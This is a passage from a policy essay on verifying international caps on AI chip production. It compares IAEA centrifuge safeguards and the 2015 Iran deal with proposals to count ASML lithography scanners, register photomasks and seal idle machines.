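Switching photomasks would leave different evidence. Suppose the factory prints accelerators on 200 of the 7,000 wafers it declared as phone chips. It gains 13,000 accelerator dies, of which 7,800 work. It loses 128,000 of its 4.5 million phone dies, but it could disguise the loss by reporting a phone-chip yield of 83.5% instead of 86%, so test results for phone chips would be a poor way to detect the switch. A mask reader would record the accelerator masks on 3,200 wafers instead of 3,000, and no change in yield can explain that difference. The factory could evade the reader only by disabling it or passing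 off an accelerator mask as a phone mask.

### Protecting factory secrets

Chipmakers would object that these checks expose some of their most valuable information. A competitor could use a factory's yield to estimate its costs, and a customer could use it to bargain over prices. Photomasks contain a customer's entire design.

Centrifuge operators had a comparable objection, and the access rules met much of it. The IAEA guide recommends fixed inspection routes that let inspectors see the pipes but not the enrichment technology. If restricting access is not enough, operators may cover sensitive equipment. Secret design documents can stay at the plant, in a store that both the state and the IAEA seal. A state may also have a sensitive step treated as a closed area, so inspectors measure the uranium entering and leaving it. The IAEA must consider the need to protect "commercial, technological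 and industrial secrets", according to the UK government's *UK IAEA Protocol Agreement Application Safeguards Non Proliferation Nuclear Weapons* (2024).

Instrument placement can also limit how much a measurement reveals. March-Leuba and colleagues note that their enrichment monitor goes on a high-pressure pipe, where pressure readings reveal less about the centrifuges than they would closer to the cascades. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* says the monitor was intended for use outside the cascade halls.

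Similar rules could protect a good deal in a chip factory. Inspectors do not need the recipe, and they could count wafers entering and leaving a room without seeing the machines inside. Exposure counters could report only the number of wafers printed with each mask, and the register could list masks by code number and product category, without the customer's name. To check the category, an inspector could look at a mask under low magnification. One 800-square-millimetre die looks very different from eight phone dies, even when the circuits are too small to make out. (This would work less well for accelerators built from several small dies.)

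Yield and product mix are harder to protect because the numbers inspectors need are themselves secret. In a centrifuge plant, the secret is in the machine, so a curtain can hide it while inspectors measure the uranium. Inspectors at a chip factory could review the records on site with staff present, as the IAEA guide suggests for some monitoring data, and report only whether the totals agreed. The company would still have to trust them not to disclose the numbers.

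Even centrifuge operators have resisted sharing this kind of data. At a 2009 conference, URENCO officials raised concerns about readings from the scales under cylinders in use, which could reveal how the company feeds and withdraws its gas. Boyer and colleagues suggested using the scales, at a minimum, to count the cylinders and show whether each was full or empty. A chip factory could likewise report its yield in bands of five percentage points, but in the example above, it could hide 9,750 dies a month within a single band.

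Baker is fairly optimistic that states would accept such intrusions if they cared enough about the agreement. Nearly all have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But the Hexapartite talks suggest that settling the details could still take years. By late 1981, according to Walker, Britain and West Germany feared that the Netherlands, their ally and co-owner of URENCO, would agree its own inspection terms for the company's plant at Almelo.

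## Whether the centrifuge rules fit chipmaking tools

The agreements with Iran limited the number of machines, kept the excess ones idle and gave other governments an estimate of Iran's breakout time. Applying the same approach to scanners would mean assuming six things:

1. Inspectors know the most that each machine can make, and the figure changes little.
2. They can confirm that an idle machine stays idle.
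3. Forbidden use leaves evidence at the machine.
4. Converting machines to forbidden use takes longer than other states need to respond.
5. Permitted uses need so few machines that a low cap does little harm.
6. Few machines exist outside the count.

The published proposals do not make the argument in this form. Any comparison below that does not cite a source is an inference from the rules and from how the two industries work.

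### Maximum output per machine

Expert estimates of the output of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge differed by a factor of three. Negotiators avoided the dispute by fixing the figure at 1.0 SWU a year and agreeing on a test for some newer models. This was reasonable because a centrifuge's capacity depends mainly on its design. To gain much more capacity per machine, Iran had to install a different model, which inspectors could recognise.

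A scanner can become faster without looking any different. In a first-quarter interview published by ASML (2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the company had raised the speed of its current EUV model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. He expected a brighter light source to raise it to 330 by 2031. Owners can also upgrade their existing machines. Finance chief Roger Dassen said in ASML's second-quarter interview (2026) that much of the upgrade business is "software led" and takes little machine time. By October, the company expected revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines to grow by about 50% in 2026 (ASML, *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

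Inspectors who looked up a scanner's speed in its delivery records could therefore be using an old figure. ASML could report the upgrades it sells, but not changes that owners make themselves. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute write that in December 2024 the United States restricted software for adapting deep-ultraviolet scanners to finer work. They add that Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own tools for this.

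A tool's speed in a factory can differ greatly from even an up-to-date rating. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that an EUV scanner processes roughly 75 wafers an hour in practice, a third of the current rating. Some of the gap comes from older machines, and many layers probably need more light than the rating assumes. Inspectors could narrow the range of estimates by repeating an agreed test after each upgrade.

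The number of exposures per wafer can change as well. Fouquet said that chipmakers testing High-NA scanners, ASML's newest type, reported needing one mask where they had needed three. With fewer exposures per wafer, a factory could finish more wafers even if each scanner's wafers per hour stayed the same.

### Keeping idle machines idle

The centrifuge rules on sealing and monitoring are probably the part that fits scanners best. Inspectors can seal a scanner or put a meter on its power supply, and an EUV machine draws roughly a megawatt. These methods are routine. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. AMC Insights (2026) compared treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

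Confirming that an entire factory has shut down is easier still. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using satellite images and electricity use to do this. But these methods would be unlikely to reveal that a few idle scanners had restarted in an otherwise busy factory, so inspectors would need a seal or meter on each idle scanner.

Seals and cameras work only while the state allows them. Iran had the IAEA remove cameras in 2022, and a government could likewise have monitoring equipment removed from its scanners.

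### Evidence of forbidden use

If inspectors find uranium enriched to 20% in a plant limited to 5%, the plant has broken the rule, whatever the operator intended. Stray particles can remain as evidence after the uranium is removed. Baker notes that inspectors can detect particles from weapon-grade enrichment at some distance, and sees "no obvious analogues for AI".

A scanner retains no trace of the patterns it has printed. The only record at the machine is its log, which the factory controls.

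Finished chips are better evidence. Scher and colleagues consider them easy to tell apart but acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a chip's appearance what it does. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but a van full of accelerators would be much harder to identify.

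They also concede that there is no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips. Uranium enriched to 90% is clearly over a 5% limit, but whether a powerful gaming graphics processor counts as an AI chip depends on the wording of the treaty. Even inspectors who could examine every mask would need a rule for classifying the masks, and designers might split an accelerator into smaller dies to stay within that rule.

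An instrument at the scanner that recorded each mask would provide the missing evidence. The agreement would then depend on the instrument, and inspectors would count scanners mainly to work out how many instruments they needed.

### Conversion and response

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was meant to give other governments about a year to notice a breakout and respond. By 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had cut that to a few weeks at most, leaving little time for diplomacy.

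A factory that already makes accelerators can produce extra ones about three months after changing its masks. That is much less than a year, but accelerators are further from the danger than weapon-grade uranium, because someone still has to install them in a data centre and train a model. Patel says that building a data centre takes less than a year and that Amazon has done it in eight months. A state with no spare data-centre space would probably need at least eight months before it could begin training, even if it started building on the day the factory changed its masks. A state with an empty data centre could begin soon after the first chips arrived.

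Other states may therefore have longer to respond than the three-month conversion time suggests, but only if inspectors learn of the change early, and they would not learn of it from a count of scanners.

### Permitted demand

A low cap on centrifuges was unusually easy to impose on Iran because it had little immediate use for large amounts of enriched uranium. Where permitted demand is large, as at most commercial enrichment plants, inspectors track the uranium and don't limit the number of centrifuges. Permitted demand for chips is also large, so in this respect the world's chip factories are much closer to commercial enrichment plants than to Iran's plant at Natanz.

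ASML expects to ship about 65 EUV scanners and 130 immersion scanners in 2026. Fouquet said in ASML's October interview that the company's customers expect demand for chips to exceed supply until at least 2028. A low cap would therefore leave some buyers with fewer chips.

Making TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers for smartphones would keep about 15 EUV scanners busy in 2026. SemiAnalysis researchers estimated that smartphones would use 437,000 of these wafers that year. Patel says that each wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures and that a scanner is available about 90% of the time. The figure of 15 also assumes that a scanner processes 75 wafers an hour. Phones also need memory, and manufacturers make some of it with EUV.

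The 437,000 wafers are a large reserve for a government willing to do without new phones, though Patel may be right that, commercially, phones and personal computers have no capacity left to give up to AI.

Cars use fewer of the chips with the finest features, but a cap broad enough to be effective could still affect car chips. Negotiators would have to include immersion scanners because China makes AI chips with them, but these machines also make many ordinary chips. The draft from Scher and colleagues defines advanced chips as those from the 28-nanometre generation or later, which includes some controllers in ordinary cars.

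### Machines outside the count

This assumption failed for centrifuges in Iran, where the IAEA no longer knows how many there are. Baker reports that the agency's older inspection system had earlier failed elsewhere, repeatedly missing undeclared facilities, including an Iraqi programme in buildings next to declared ones. The stronger system that followed, which gives inspectors more access to investigate suspected secret sites, has had no known major failure.

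The assumption is much safer for EUV scanners. Patel put the number in use in early 2026 at 250 to 300, all from ASML. The company takes each machine apart, ships it on many planes, and needs many months to reassemble and test it at the customer's factory. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV scanner. But *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the prototype will reportedly not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest.

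CNAS considers China's easy access to older scanners, which are harder to count, the real threat. Patel expects China to be making deep-ultraviolet scanners without foreign parts by 2030, possibly around 100 a year, but calls the number "a shot in the dark". A good count at the start of an agreement could therefore be out of date within a few years unless inspectors also monitored the factories that make scanners and their lenses.

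### A centrifuge or a machine for making centrifuges

Scanners and centrifuges both process material at a measurable rate, and a plant's capacity depends on how many of the machines it has. EUV scanners are also scarce and specialised, which is why counting them is attractive.

But a centrifuge does little except separate isotopes, while a scanner prints whatever is on the mask. In that respect, the scanner is more like the flow-forming machines that Iran used to make both centrifuge rotors and missile parts. It also has a similar place in the chain of production. Flow-forming machines make rotors for the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a bomb, and scanners make chips for the data centres that train AI models, so the closest counterpart of the centrifuge is the AI chip.

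The 2015 Iran deal's rules on flow-forming machines are a better model for a rule on the use of scanners than its rules on centrifuges. The deal did not cap the number of flow-forming machines, but had inspectors monitor them and count the centrifuge rotors they made. The equivalent for chips would be to monitor the scanners, register the AI dies they make, and cap the number of chips rather than the number of scanners.

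The deal also required Iran to get approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports, a requirement that Baker describes as the deal's one novel monitoring mechanism. Article VI of the MIRI draft similarly requires the Executive Council's approval for sales of AI chipmaking equipment. American export controls already treat chipmaking tools as dual-use equipment. According to IAPS, an exporter may need a licence because of the type of machine, the buyer or what the buyer intends to make.

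The comparison understates the value of counting scanners. Flow-forming machines are common in ordinary industry, so Iran could have used one that inspectors did not know about. A state could not easily get an undeclared EUV scanner. An inventory would therefore be more useful for scanners than it was for workshop machines, although inspectors would learn no more from it about what the machines make. There would also be far more products to track, since a single factory can make hundreds of thousands of accelerator dies a month, while inspectors had to track thousands of rotors.

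### When an upper bound is enough

Defenders of a scanner count could reply that, for some agreements, inspectors may only need to know the most each factory could make, not what it actually makes.

The clearest example is a complete halt in chip production, because the product mix no longer matters and inspectors only have to confirm that every scanner on the list is off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a halt in AI chip production feasible because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the EUV machines. But if the halt covers only AI chips and factories still make phone chips, the scanners keep running and counting them is no longer enough. Scher and colleagues note that even a ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring to confirm that factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

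An upper bound can also expose an impossible declaration. A state might exaggerate its production to obtain a larger quota or to pass off smuggled chips as its own. If it declared more wafers than its scanners could process, inspectors would know something was wrong. This check is useful for a factory running near full capacity, but weak for one with a lot of spare capacity. China's 90 scanners from 2024 could in theory have produced 43 million dies a year. If Huawei had declared its 2.9 million dies from TSMC as Chinese production, they would have fitted easily within that limit.

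Counting tools may be most practical as an early warning. A new factory takes two to three years to build, and ASML has orders for 2028, so a state's purchases show its plans well before the factory makes its first wafers. Inspectors would look for unexpected growth and could tolerate an error in the ceiling as long as the error stayed about the same. But commercial demand is growing quickly too. If ASML's capacity rises by 30% in each of the next two years, it could ship about 110 EUV scanners in 2028, and a military programme that bought ten of them might not stand out. The count would also miss growth from upgrades and from switching masks.

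A scanner count gives only an upper bound on production, so it cannot show whether a state is complying with a cap on AI chips unless the state has so few scanners that it could not reach the cap even if it made nothing but accelerators. For example, a state allowed to make 200,000 accelerators a year might have enough scanners to make two million. The count would be consistent with both full compliance and production at ten times the limit.

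### Three cases

A factory with 100 scanners might report that it processes 10,000 wafers a month at 60% utilisation. At full utilisation it could process about 16,700, so it has unused capacity for 6,700 more. With 65 dies per wafer, a yield of 60%, two dies per accelerator and 90% of packages working, that would be enough for about 117,000 accelerators a month. An inspector who only counted the scanners could not tell whether the factory was making these extra accelerators.

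The rules for idle centrifuges could help, but the factory might first have to move its work onto fewer scanners. At 60% utilisation, all 100 scanners may be in use but waiting for wafers 40% of the time, which leaves inspectors with nothing to seal. If the factory moved the work onto 75 scanners, those would run at 80% utilisation and inspectors could seal the other 25. The most the factory could hide would fall from 6,700 wafers a month to 2,500, but the factory would lose some of its ability to handle breakdowns and surges in demand.

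Suppose that a factory running at full capacity switches 2,000 wafers a month from phone chips to accelerators, starting on 1 January. The number of scanners and their utilisation stay the same. The first accelerators are ready in April, so a report on finished chips for the first quarter shows nothing unusual. By the end of June, the factory has made about 105,000 accelerators, and inspectors who rely on quarterly output reports learn about them in July. They could have detected the switch in January from a register of masks in use. Orders for more than 900,000 HBM stacks would have been another early sign.

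Ordinary business can cause sudden shifts. Patel says that capacity for Google's AI chips rose several times within six weeks in 2025, so quickly that Google had to explain to TSMC why it needed the increase. Inspectors would therefore have to compare a shift with what the agreement allowed, rather than treat its suddenness as suspicious.

The centrifuge rules fit much better when a state puts old scanners in storage. Iran kept about 13,400 excess centrifuges at Natanz after the 2015 deal and probably reinstalled some later. To prevent the same with scanners, an agreement could count stored ones as installed until inspectors had confirmed their destruction. The draft from Scher and colleagues has such a rule for broken and surplus AI chips, but not for scanners. Under that draft, monitoring of a chip factory ends once inspectors have overseen its closure or conversion, so negotiators would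 need to add a rule for the machines inside.

A state that takes its scanners apart and moves them may need months to put them back into service, but it could restart them much sooner if it leaves them in the factory with the power off. Inspectors could lengthen the delay by storing the light sources or lenses in another country, as critics of the Iran deal proposed for centrifuge parts. Owners might prefer to sell their scanners rather than store them, so an inventory would have to follow old scanners to their new owners. ASML (2026) sold 17 used lithography machines in the first half of the year, alongside 153 new ones.

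### Charging every scanner at its full AI output

Counting scanners could be enough for a cap on AI chips if each scanner counted against a state's allowance as though it made only AI chips. Inspectors would not need to know the product mix, and a factory would gain nothing under the rule by secretly switching masks.

According to Patel, making enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre, including their memory, takes about 2 million EUV exposures. For comparison, OpenAI had roughly two gigawatts of computing capacity in total at the end of 2025. The table shows roughly how many EUV scanners a worldwide cap of ten gigawatts of new chips a year would allow, if each scanner is available 90% of the time.

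| Assumed speed | Exposures per scanner per year | Scanners under a 10-gigawatt cap |
|---|---|---|
| 75 wafers an hour, Patel's practical figure | 590,000 | 34 |
| 230 wafers an hour, the current rating | 1.8 million | 11 |
| 330 wafers an hour, ASML's goal for 2031 | 2.6 million | 8 |

Even at the slowest speed, the rule would allow only 34 of the 250 to 300 scanners in use in early 2026 to run. The 15 needed for 3-nanometre phone chips would take up more than four gigawatts of the allowance but make no accelerators. The other 19 would have to supply everything else made with EUV, including memory, computer processors and AI chips. More than 200 scanners would stand idle. Patel puts the price of an EUV scanner at $150 million for early models and up to $400 million for recent ones.

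Negotiators could avoid this damage by setting a higher cap. To keep all the existing scanners running, they would need to allow about 75 to 90 gigawatts a year at the practical speed. But that cap would barely restrain AI, because every one of those scanners could switch to AI chips. A cap low enough to restrain AI would shut down much of the rest of the industry.

The rule could work better as a default. If a factory accepted mask readers and inspections of finished chips, only the AI chips it made could count toward the limit, while all other factories would have their full capacity counted. A phone-chip manufacturer would then have a strong reason to let inspectors in. Nuclear inspections already offer a milder incentive. According to Baker, the IAEA relaxes its checks at declared sites once it is confident that a state has no secret ones. But counting only a factory's AI chips would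 require the same intrusive monitoring that a simple scanner count was supposed to avoid.
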